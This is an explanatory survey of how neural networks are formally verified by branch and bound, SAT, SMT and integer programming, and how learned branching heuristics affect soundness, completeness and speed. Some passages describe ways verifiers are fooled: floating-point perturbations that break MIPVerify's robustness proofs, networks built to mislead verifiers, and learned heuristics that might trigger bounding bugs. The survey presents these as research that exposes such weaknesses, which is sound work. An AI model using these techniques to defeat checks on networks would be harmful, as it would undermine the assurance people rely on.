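# Machine-Learned Solver Heuristics and the Verification of Neural Networks

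## How neural networks are verified by search

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region, or finding an input that violates the property. Testing individual inputs cannot prove that the property holds throughout the region, because a region of possible images or sensor readings contains too many to test. Verification programs, called verifiers, instead search by dividing the region into cases and trying to settle each one with a calculation that covers all its points at once. If the calculation is too imprecise to settle a case, the verifier divides that case again. General solvers for logical and numerical constraints work in much the same way, and many verifiers use one internally.

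At nearly every step, the search allows several next moves. The rule for picking one is called a heuristic, and it can determine whether a run takes a second or exceeds any reasonable time limit. Engineers have long written these rules by hand. Researchers now also train machine-learning models to make the choices or have language models write the rules, partly because learned models might then help verify other learned models.

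### The property to prove

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, put the problem in a standard form. Given a network f with a single number as its output and a region C of inputs, prove or refute:

for all x in C, f(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cat". Let C be the set of images in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in the photograph by at most a small amount ε, and let f(x) be the classifier's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". If f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C, no change of that size can make "dog" score higher than "cat". A classifier with ten labels needs nine such comparisons. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to combine them into one by adding layers that compute the smallest of the nine differences.

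*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applied this check to a classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. It found a misclassified variant for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified other kinds of properties in prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. It proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

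A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Under a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some properties undecided, though Tjeng and colleagues point out that it can decide more of them with a longer limit.

### Bounds and relaxations

Much of this research concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of earlier values and outputs max(0, z). It is inactive when z is negative, with output 0, and active when z is positive, with output z. Verification is difficult because these phases are unknown. If the phase of every ReLU were fixed, the network would be a single linear function, and minimizing a linear function under linear constraints is linear programming, for which fast methods exist.

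A verifier can determine in advance whether some neurons are active or inactive. Starting from the range of each input, it computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every neuron's pre-activation value z, one layer at a time. Over the whole input region, the neuron is inactive if u ≤ 0 and active if l ≥ 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and only unstable neurons require the search to consider both cases. Tight bounds therefore save a great deal of search. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds over all possible images instead of only the small region around the image in question, the average solving time on a digit classifier rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from about 2 to about 650.

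For the unstable neurons a verifier uses a relaxation, an easier problem that contains every solution of the original. The usual relaxation of a ReLU with output y is a triangle:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities follow the ReLU exactly, and the third bounds it from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle's area is −lu/2, so tighter bounds leave less slack. After the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle, linear programming gives a lower bound on f over C. If that bound is at least 0, the property holds. If it is negative, either the property is false or the triangles are too loose, and the verifier cannot yet tell which.

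Solving thousands of linear programs makes a search slow, so Xu and colleagues mostly used a rougher method, bound propagation. It replaces the two lower edges of the triangle with one line, y ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1, and passes linear inequalities backwards through the network layer by layer. Every slope in that range gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the result. A graphics processor can also handle many cases at once. Their verifier ran about 30 times faster than a basic one that used linear programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in that year's contest again combined bound propagation with branch and bound.

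### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the loop that turns loose bounds into a definite answer.

1. Compute a lower bound on f over the current case, starting with all of C.
2. If the bound is at least 0, discard the case, since it cannot contain a violation.
3. Otherwise look for an actual input in the case with f(x) < 0. If one turns up, stop: the property is false.
4. If none turns up, split the case in two, for example by making one unstable ReLU inactive in one half and active in the other, and return to step 1 with each half.

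When no cases remain, the property is true. Splitting a neuron removes the need for its triangle, and the new constraint (z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0) can narrow the ranges of other neurons until some of them also become stable.

Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers with different origins fit this loop and differ only in how they pick the next case, split it and compute bounds. A verifier can also split the range of an input, which worked well in their experiments on small problems with few inputs. It works poorly on image networks, because trying thousands of pixels takes a lot of computation and the inputs offer only a small share of the possible splits. The rule that picks which neuron or input to split is called the branching heuristic. The same paper introduced BaBSR, a hand-designed rule that scores every unstable ReLU by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the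 bound.

Splits can contradict each other, leaving a case that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues found that bound propagation alone can fail to detect this, so the loop may not prove a true property even after it has split every ReLU. They restored completeness by calling a linear program where a case might be empty.

### SAT, SMT and mixed-integer programming

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or negated variables, and every clause must hold. Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out which other values this forces. If all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true. If this process leads to a contradiction, the solver traces the cause and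 records it as a new clause. For example, if the contradiction came from a and b both being true, the new clause is "not a, or not b". The solver then jumps back to the earliest decision level at which the new clause forces a value, undoing every later decision. The new clause is valid throughout the search, as *G-RRM* (2026) notes, so the same combination cannot cause another contradiction while the solver keeps the clause.

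CDCL leaves at least four choices to heuristics:

- **Branching**, or which variable comes next. A common rule is VSIDS. In the version that *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) analyses, a variable gains score whenever it appears in a newly learned clause, all scores shrink by a constant factor after each conflict, and the solver takes the unassigned variable with the highest score.
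- **Phase**, or which value to try first. Solvers usually repeat the value that the variable last had.
- **Restarts**, or when to abandon the current assignment. According to *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024), a restart wipes the assignment but keeps the learned clauses, the variable order and the remembered phases.
- **Clause deletion**, or which learned clauses to drop before they clog memory. *Accelerating Discrete Facility Layout Optimization* (2025) describes the usual measure, the number of separate decision levels that a clause involves. Solvers prefer to keep clauses with a low number.

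A SAT formula has no real numbers, so it cannot encode an entire ordinary network. Instead, the formula uses one true-or-false variable for the phase of each unstable neuron, and a second program does the arithmetic.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) divides the work between a SAT engine and a "theory solver". The SAT engine proposes a combination of choices, the theory solver checks whether they are consistent, here in linear arithmetic, and any conflict goes back to the SAT engine. The naive encoding writes each ReLU as "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z", and Katz and colleagues reported that the resulting explosion of cases occurs in practice as well as in theory. Their solver, Reluplex, instead treats ReLU as a basic relation. It keeps a tentative value for every variable, allows some ReLUs to be violated temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two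 cases only when repairs keep failing. An SMT solver therefore has to make all the choices that CDCL makes, as well as others such as which violation to repair and when to split. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, also combines CDCL with a theory solver designed for neural networks.

Mixed-integer programming adds to linear programming the demand that certain variables be whole numbers. The solver first ignores that demand, which gives a relaxation, and then branches: it takes a variable with a fractional value, say 0.4, and creates one case where the variable is 0 and another where it is 1. Besides the variable, the solver must choose which open case to treat next and which cuts to add. A cut is an extra inequality that removes fractional solutions and no whole-number ones. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU exactly with one 0/1 variable a:

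y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle from before, so a general integer-programming solver and a specialised verifier can start from the same relaxation. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, also uses cuts, a technique from integer programming, to tighten its bounds.

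### Why the problem is hard

Every unstable neuron has two possible phases, so N unstable neurons allow up to 2^N combinations, or about a million when N is 20. Each of the collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* has 300 ReLUs, which would allow about 10^90 combinations if all were unstable. Bounds usually rule out most of these combinations, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that no method can do so for every network.

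Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. NP-completeness requires, in part, that a violation can be checked in polynomial time given a suitable certificate. The original proof used the violating input as the certificate, without showing that one of polynomial size exists whenever there is a violation. The repaired proof uses the phase of each ReLU instead, and a linear program then completes the check.

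The problem is also at least as hard as SAT, because one can build a network that computes a formula. If x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, just like a clause with three variables. The sum of these outputs equals the number of clauses only when all the clauses hold. Network inputs can be fractions, however, so the construction must also check that each input is 0 or 1. The original check accepted some fractions. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

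A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve SAT quickly, and P would equal NP. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, but becomes tractable under a fixed cap on the number of ReLUs. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a typical network is not necessarily hard to verify, and heuristics are useful outside the worst case. To catch bugs in verifiers, the VNN-COMP organisers include a benchmark of 100 random SAT formulas with known answers, written as ReLU networks.

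### An example with two neurons

The order of splits matters even in a tiny network. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use one with inputs x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the output

f = −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Neuron 1 is the ReLU of 2x1, and neuron 2 is the ReLU of x1 − x2. Both are unstable. To prove the property f ≤ 0, which is the standard form for −f, the verifier needs an upper bound on f of 0 or less. The triangles alone give an upper bound of 2/3, which is too high to prove the property.

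Splitting neuron 2 first completes the proof in two cases. Where neuron 2 is inactive, f = −ReLU(2x1), which is never positive. Where it is active, x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, so neuron 1 is active too and f = −2x1 + x1 − x2 = −x1 − x2, which is also never positive.

The verifier could also split neuron 1 first. Where neuron 1 is inactive, x1 ≤ 0, so neuron 2 is also inactive and f = 0. Where neuron 1 is active, x1 − x2 can be anything from −1 to 1. The triangle for neuron 2 then allows outputs up to (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and at x1 = x2 = 0 this gives an upper bound on f of 1/2. The verifier therefore has to split neuron 2 as well and ends up with three cases.

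Swisa and Katz also ask whether the same network's output f can be −0.5 or lower. If the verifier splits on neuron 1 first, it can discard the inactive case, where f = 0. If it splits on neuron 2 first, it can discard neither case, because both contain inputs that give such an output. In the inactive case, x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.7 give f = −0.6, and in the active case, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give f = −1. (The paper says that neuron 1's phase remains open in both cases, but in the active one it is fixed by x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0.) The best first split therefore depends on the property, and no fixed ranking of the neurons is best for both questions. The advantage of splitting on neuron 1 first is less certain for the second question, because a lucky guess at an input would end the search in either order. Order matters most when there is no violation to find and the verifier must rule out every case.

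### Strong branching

Strong branching chooses a split by trying every candidate, computing the bounds of the two resulting cases and keeping the candidate with the best improvement. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, describe a common score, the product of the two improvements, which favours splits that help on both sides. For the property f ≤ 0 in the example, splitting neuron 2 lowers the bound from 2/3 to 0 in both cases and scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Splitting neuron 1 lowers it to 0 in one case and only to 1/2 in the other, and scores 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, so strong branching correctly chooses neuron 2. For the question about −0.5, it chooses neuron 1, the only neuron whose split improves a bound.

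That decision took four bound computations for a network of two neurons. With K candidates, strong branching solves 2K linear programs per decision, so 1,000 unstable neurons would require 2,000 linear programs before the first split and a similar number before many of the later ones. In return, strong branching tends to produce a small search tree. Dey and colleagues compared its trees with the smallest possible ones on several families of integer programs and found them within a factor of two. Their method for finding the smallest tree takes time exponential in the number of variables, so the comparison covers only small problems. Strong branching is also greedy, and the same paper constructs problems on which its tree is exponentially larger than necessary.

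Faster variants of strong branching test fewer candidates or stop each linear program early, though *CAMBranch* (2024) notes that this does not change the underlying complexity. FSB, a heuristic for neural network verification, likewise shortlists neurons using scores that are quick to compute before it tests them. A trained model is another option, if it can predict strong branching's choice without solving the linear programs. Dey and colleagues observe that almost all recent work on better branching decisions had taken this approach.

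### Reading the results

Most experiments report how many problems a program solved within a time limit. A timeout leaves the property neither proved nor refuted. At VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The SAT Competition guards against errors more strictly. Its *Competition Tracks* page requires solvers in the main track to supply certificates, which are records of their reasoning that a separate program can check. For VNN-COMP, certificates for proved properties are still a long-term goal.

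A solved count mixes easy problems with hard ones. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, settled 1,551. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, propagates bounds once or twice and never splits. Close to half of the instances therefore needed no branching, and a better branching heuristic could not help with those. Timeouts also vary widely between networks. For one of the contest's benchmarks, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5% timed out overall, but the share ranged from 1.3% for one network to 14.3% for another.

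When comparing solvers, the time limit and hardware matter as much as the number of problems solved. In the 2026 SAT Competition, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the best single-core solver solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the best 32-core solver solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and an 800-core solver solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds.

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, which combines speed and success in one figure. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so a lower score is better. If the limit is 5,000 seconds and a solver finishes two problems in 100 and 900 seconds but fails on a third, its PAR-2 is (100 + 900 + 10,000)/3, or about 3,667. Failures also make up most of the score in real contests. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition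 2025* that the winner solved 327 of 400 problems with a PAR-2 of 2,264.73, of which the 73 failures account for 1,825. The solver that solves the most problems does not always rank first. In that year's parallel ranking for satisfiable formulas, the solver with the most solved problems, 172, came third, behind faster ones that had solved 171 and 169.

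## Theory: what a learned heuristic can and cannot change

A badly trained model can slow a verifier down wherever the search uses it. Whether it can also make the verifier return a wrong answer depends on how the verifier uses the model's output.

### Three roles for a learned component

A learned component may choose among steps that are all valid. Branching is the main example, since a verifier may split any unstable neuron. Other examples are the order in which the verifier processes open cases and, in a SAT solver, when to restart and which phase to assign a variable.

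A learned heuristic may also propose something that ordinary code then checks. If a model produces a candidate counterexample, the verifier runs the network on it and checks the output. If a model produces slopes for bound propagation, the verifier can force them into the valid range from 0 to 1, so poor slopes only loosen the bounds. Learned dual bounds use the same principle. A model could even write a whole proof, provided that a checker verifies every step.

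Finally, the component may give the verdict itself, as the neural network NeuroSAT does when it classifies a formula as unsatisfiable. This can also happen less obviously within an ordinary search. Suppose a model predicts which open cases contain a violation. The verifier can use these predictions just to decide which cases to explore first. But if it drops the unlikely cases and still reports the property as proved, part of the verdict depends on the model's unchecked prediction that those cases contain no violation.

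### Why a bad split cannot prove a false property

Let any rule at all choose the splits in branch and bound: a trained network, a coin, or an adversary who wants the verifier to fail. Suppose the property is false, so that some input x* in C has f(x*) < 0. Then x* always lies in an open case:

1. At the start the only case is C, which contains x*.
2. When the verifier splits a case containing x* on a neuron with pre-activation z, the value of z at x* is either at most 0 or at least 0. At least one half therefore contains x*.
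3. The verifier discards a case only if a valid lower bound on f over that case is at least 0. No case containing x* has such a bound, because f(x*) < 0.

An open case therefore always remains, so the verifier never reports the property as proved. The proof assumes only that the halves cover the case and that the bounds are valid, so it holds whatever rule picked the neuron. CDCL is similarly safe because every learned clause follows from the formula, whatever order of decisions led to it.

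Completeness requires more of the heuristic, which must pick a neuron that is still unstable in the current case. With N unstable neurons, each path in the search then contains at most N splits. At the end of a path every phase is known, so a linear program settles the case exactly. A rule that kept picking a neuron it had already split would never finish, because each split would produce an empty case and a copy of the old one. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the search as sound in general but certain to terminate only with appropriate splitting strategies. As a safeguard, the solver can have the model score the neurons and then split the highest-scoring one that is still unstable. Splits on input ranges need a different safeguard, since a rule could keep cutting ever thinner slices off one range and never finish.

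A branching step can also return bounds along with its choice of neuron, and these bounds need checking even though the choice does not. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try splits several levels deep before committing to one, and one of their two verifiers keeps the bounds found in these trials. If a trial split gives y ≥ 1 in one half and y ≥ −3 in the other, only y ≥ −3 holds for the whole case. Their theorem and algorithm correctly keep the looser bound, but a sentence in the printed proof sketch reverses this, and a verifier that followed it would be unsound.

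### The regress objection

Using learned models to verify learned models invites an obvious objection. If network A is too opaque to trust without verification, and network B helps verify it, then someone has to verify B too, perhaps with the help of a network C, and so on.

When B only chooses steps or makes proposals that other code checks, there is no regress. The argument above holds for every possible B, so we can trust the result without knowing anything about B, whose mistakes show up as timeouts. When B gives the verdict, the objection succeeds, because trust in A then depends on trust in B. Proposals for AI-assisted assurance are therefore much better justified when the model supplies a proof than when it supplies an unchecked verdict.

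The result still depends on several conventional assumptions. The bounding code must compute valid bounds, and floating-point errors must not invalidate them. The encoding must describe the actual network and the intended property, which is not trivial. Ladner and colleagues report that the contest's old format for properties had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted subtly different inputs. A new version with a formal grammar came into use in 2026. The specification must also capture what people care about. For example, a proof that no pixel change below ε alters the label does not cover rotated photographs or show that the original label was correct.

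### Wrong verdicts from bugs and rounding

Errors in this trusted part do occur, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for a difficult property. To get around this, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks. This left 206 known violations that strong attacks could not find, and any verifier that claims to prove a property with one of these violations has a bug.

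Three well-known verifiers did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the SMT-based verifier that Isac and colleagues also use. The first two failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both used the same bounding library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou 2023 reported proofs of 19 of 20 false properties of two vision transformers, and its developers suspect that the interface to an external solver is at fault.

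Contests usually catch errors by comparing the answers of different tools. That check is weak when two tools share a library, and it fails when no tool can find the counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported every property in a vision transformer benchmark as proved, but the results later turned out to be unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of planted violations that the α,β-CROWN team has since proposed for the contest.

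The pooling bug also shows the limit of the soundness argument. On one network with nine planted violations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties when they split neurons. When they split input ranges instead, α,β-CROWN "proved" six and NeuralSAT three. So when the bounds are invalid, the way a verifier splits can affect how many false proofs it produces. Training a heuristic to find quick proofs would favour splits that trigger such a bug, because an invalid bound closes a case very quickly. The fault would still be in the bounding code, but a learned rule could trigger it more often than a hand-written one.

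Rounding can make a verifier wrong even when its code has no bugs. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this in MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, had the verifier find the nearby image with the smallest margin, and then changed pixels at random by around 10⁻⁷ until the real network gave a different label. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 used a fast convolution method for graphics processors. The results show that someone who controls the input can find violations,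 but 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary does not guarantee protection against rounding errors. A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this keeps the bounds valid only for a particular way of running the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that even verifiers that handle their own rounding carefully bound the output of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network computes something slightly different. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and these misled every verifier they tested.

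Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the input constraints exactly. A tool still received its points if the output missed the output constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, but its answer no longer counted against another tool's proof.

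### Certificates and the cost of checking them

Certificates shrink the part that needs trust from the whole solver, with all its heuristics and optimisations, to a much simpler checker.

Proof checking is routine in SAT solving. The solver logs each clause it learns. To check a clause, the checker typically assumes that the clause is false, works out which values this forces, and looks for a contradiction. The last clause in the log is the empty one, which no assignment can satisfy. The check does not depend on why the solver branched as it did. SAT Competition's *Output Format* page lists the checkers for the 2026 main track, and the pipelines include formally verified checkers.

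It is harder to say how much proof checking reduces a solver's performance. In 2026, SAtRes, the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, entered a variant that checked its proofs in real time, and reports that it performed significantly worse than the standard version. But the variant also used a different underlying solver, so checking may explain only part of the gap. The group has developed a format that lets many processors write and check a proof in parallel.

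For neural networks, a violation is its own certificate, since anyone can run the network on the input. A proved property needs a record of the search tree, with a reason for closing each final case. Isac and colleagues added such records to Marabou. One of their examples has two inputs, x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. Neuron 1 is v1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and neuron 2, which is also the output, is ReLU(−2·v1). The task is to show that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three final cases:

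- If neuron 1 is inactive, then x1 − x2 ≤ 0. But x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, then −2(x1 − x2) ≥ 0. But −2(x1 − x2) is at most −2.

Each contradiction comes from adding up multiples of the network's equations and inserting the known bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so the certificate only has to store the multipliers. The checker walks through the tree, confirms that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, and computes the sums. It would therefore catch errors in both the splitting code and the bounds.

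Isac and colleagues tested proof production in Marabou on the collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, with more than 1.46 million final cases in total. The proof check failed for 77 of those cases, spread over 16 properties, and a more precise SMT solver then confirmed all 77 in under 20 seconds each. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took less time than finding it. These figures are encouraging, but the 5.7% is relative to a reduced version of Marabou, because the researchers had to switch off some bounding techniques that the proof system did not yet support. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which still had to be trusted.

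The larger problem is the size of the tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. No proof format can give short proofs for all true properties unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that trimming makes proofs 37–82% smaller and 30–88% faster to check, but adds 7–20% to verification time. A better branching heuristic also shortens the proof by making the tree smaller.

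Other work reduces the assumptions that the checker relies on. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a checker can use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, in time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a proof checker for Marabou, written in a system that can also prove the checker correct. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses the encoding by defining a network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it. Certificates deal well with rounding inside the verifier, but a proof about exact arithmetic still leaves the gap between the ideal network and the deployed one, which Szász and colleagues exploited.

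### Limits that no branching rule can remove

A heuristic only chooses among the steps a solver can take, so if every proof built from those steps is long, no heuristic can make the solver find a proof quickly.

The classic example is the pigeonhole formula, which states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, and is therefore unsatisfiable. It has a true-or-false variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. CDCL derives its clauses by resolution, a rule that combines "a or b" with "not a, or c" to give "b or c". A CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" therefore contains a resolution proof of roughly the same length. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of every resolution proof of the pigeonhole formula is exponential in n. Plain CDCL must therefore take exponential time on these formulas, even if it 
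always chooses the best variable to branch on.

Solvers can get around this limit by adding new kinds of steps. An integer-programming solver can add up inequalities to show that the pigeons need at least n + 1 places but the holes offer at most n. A SAT solver can use symmetry breaking, which exploits the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable. The winner of the main track at the 2026 SAT Competition combined a symmetry-breaking tool, Satsuma, with the CDCL solver Kissat.

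Branch and bound has a similar weakness. In Robert Jeroslow's 1974 example, the solver must find n variables, each 0 or 1, with 2(x1 + … + xn) = n, where n is odd. There is no solution, since the left side is even. But if a case fixes at most (n − 1)/2 variables, the others can take fractional values that make up the sum, so the relaxation has a solution and the solver cannot discard the case. Every rule for choosing which variable to branch on therefore produces at least 2^((n−1)/2) cases, about a million for n = 41. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Branch-and-Cut* (2021) points out that a single split on the whole sum, into "at most (n − 1)/2" and "at least (n + 1)/2", proves in a three-node tree that no solution exists.

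The same obstacle arises in a ReLU network. For n odd and inputs between 0 and 1, take

f(x) = |x1 + … + xn − n/2| + min(x1, 1 − x1) + … + min(xn, 1 − xn) − 1/2.

A small network computes this, because min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The property f ≥ 0 is true because rounding every input to 0 or 1 changes the sum by at most the total of the min terms, and the rounded sum is a whole number, at least 1/2 away from n/2. But the triangle relaxation of ReLU(2x − 1) allows its output to be as high as x, which makes the min term 0. If at most (n − 1)/2 of these neurons are split, the relaxation can still make every term but the last zero, so the bound stays at −1/2. A verifier that splits one ReLU at a time and bounds each case with triangles therefore needs at least 2^((n−1)/2) cases, however it chooses the neurons. With the integer-programming encoding, a split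 on how many of the n neurons are active would again settle the property in two cases.

These examples are constructed, so networks in actual use may not behave this way. But the examples show that there is a limit to what better branching alone can achieve, and that learned cuts or new kinds of splits could in principle exceed it.

### What theory says about learning to branch

Below that ceiling, the choice of rule can matter enormously. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Branch*, studied a common family of scores for integer programs. Each candidate split improves the bound by some amount in each of its two cases, and the score is

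μ × (smaller improvement) + (1 − μ) × (larger improvement),

with μ between 0 and 1. Researchers had recommended μ = 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1 at various times, and the open-source solver SCIP used 5/6 for every problem.

Balcan and colleagues proved that no fixed setting of μ works well on every problem. For any threshold between 1/3 and 1/2, they built problems on which every μ below the threshold gives a tree of constant size and every μ above it gives a tree of 2^((n−4)/2) nodes. Each problem joins a large copy of Jeroslow's example to a copy with three variables. Refuting either copy is enough to refute the whole problem, and μ determines which copy the solver works on first. They also mixed such problems into distributions where only a narrow range of μ works, so a fixed list of settings can miss every good value.

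They instead learn μ from sample problems and bound the number of samples needed. As μ varies, the tree for a given problem changes only when a different variable gets the top score at some node. The range of μ therefore splits into at most 2^(n(n−1)/2) × n^n intervals, each with a single tree. The logarithm of that number grows like n², so by standard learning theory the required sample size also grows like n². If solvers stop at κ nodes, the average tree size over m samples differs from the true average by at most κn/√m, up to constant factors and a term for the confidence level. This bound holds for every μ at once, so with enough samples, the setting that does best on them gives an average tree size close to that of the best setting overall.

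Growth like n² is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible trees, but for n = 100 and an error of 5% of κ, the formula still requires about 4 million sample problems, before constant factors. Balcan and colleagues give other bounds that need far fewer when the data is well behaved. The guarantee applies only to new problems from the same distribution as the samples. It is also relative to the best μ, which may itself produce trees far from the best possible. Because it concerns a weighted mix of existing scores, it does not carry over directly to a neural network with thousands of parameters.

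Many learned heuristics imitate strong branching, but matching its scores closely does not guarantee a small search tree. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (Cheng and Basu, 2026) constructs problems on which a model can match strong branching's scores as closely as one likes at every node and still need far more nodes. Strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes, while the imitator needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 20, that is 41 nodes against more than two million. The solver acts only on which score is highest, so when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny error can change the decision. Even if the model's scores match strong branching's exactly, breaking ties differently can have the same effect.

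A few departures from strong branching can make the search tree much larger. In another of their constructions, strong branching makes n decisions, and a rule that departs from k of them produces at least 2^(k+1) × n/7 nodes. With n = 100, a rule that agrees with strong branching 90% of the time can turn a tree of 201 nodes into one of more than 29,000.

Small changes to cuts can matter just as much, so numerical safety can conflict with speed. Solvers often loosen a cut slightly so that rounding errors cannot make it exclude a genuine solution. Cheng and Basu give problems that need only one node with the exact cuts but exponentially many when the cuts are loosened by an arbitrarily small amount.

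These results all concern the worst case, and Cheng and Basu stress that they do not contradict the good results of learned rules on real families of problems. They do undermine the common practice of evaluating a rule by how accurately it predicts strong branching's choices. That accuracy by itself is a poor guide to how fast the solver will run, so a convincing experiment has to report tree sizes or solving times.

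## Experiments with neural networks inside SAT, SMT and integer-programming solvers

Researchers have used machine learning to choose among whole solvers, and more recently have had language models write solver code. Others have put a trained model inside an existing solver to suggest which variable to branch on or which value to try first. Some of these experiments report fewer decisions and others report less running time. Making fewer decisions does not guarantee a shorter running time, because a neural network takes far longer to run than a hand-written rule.

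### Turning a formula into a graph

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, but a SAT formula can have any number of variables, and renaming them or reordering the clauses doesn't change whether it is satisfiable. Graph neural networks (GNNs) suit such data because they compute a vector for each node of a graph by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours.

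Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built a graph that much of the later work adapts. It has one node for each literal, meaning a variable or its negation, and one for each clause. An edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, and a second type of edge joins each literal to its negation. All literals start with the same vector, as do all clauses, and the network then runs several rounds of message passing:

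1. For every clause, it adds up the messages from the clause's literals and uses the sum to update the clause's vector.
2. For every literal, it adds up the messages from the clauses that contain it. It uses this sum, together with the vector of the literal's negation, to update the literal's vector.

Small neural networks compute the messages and updates. Every node of a given type uses the same networks, so one trained model works on formulas of any size.

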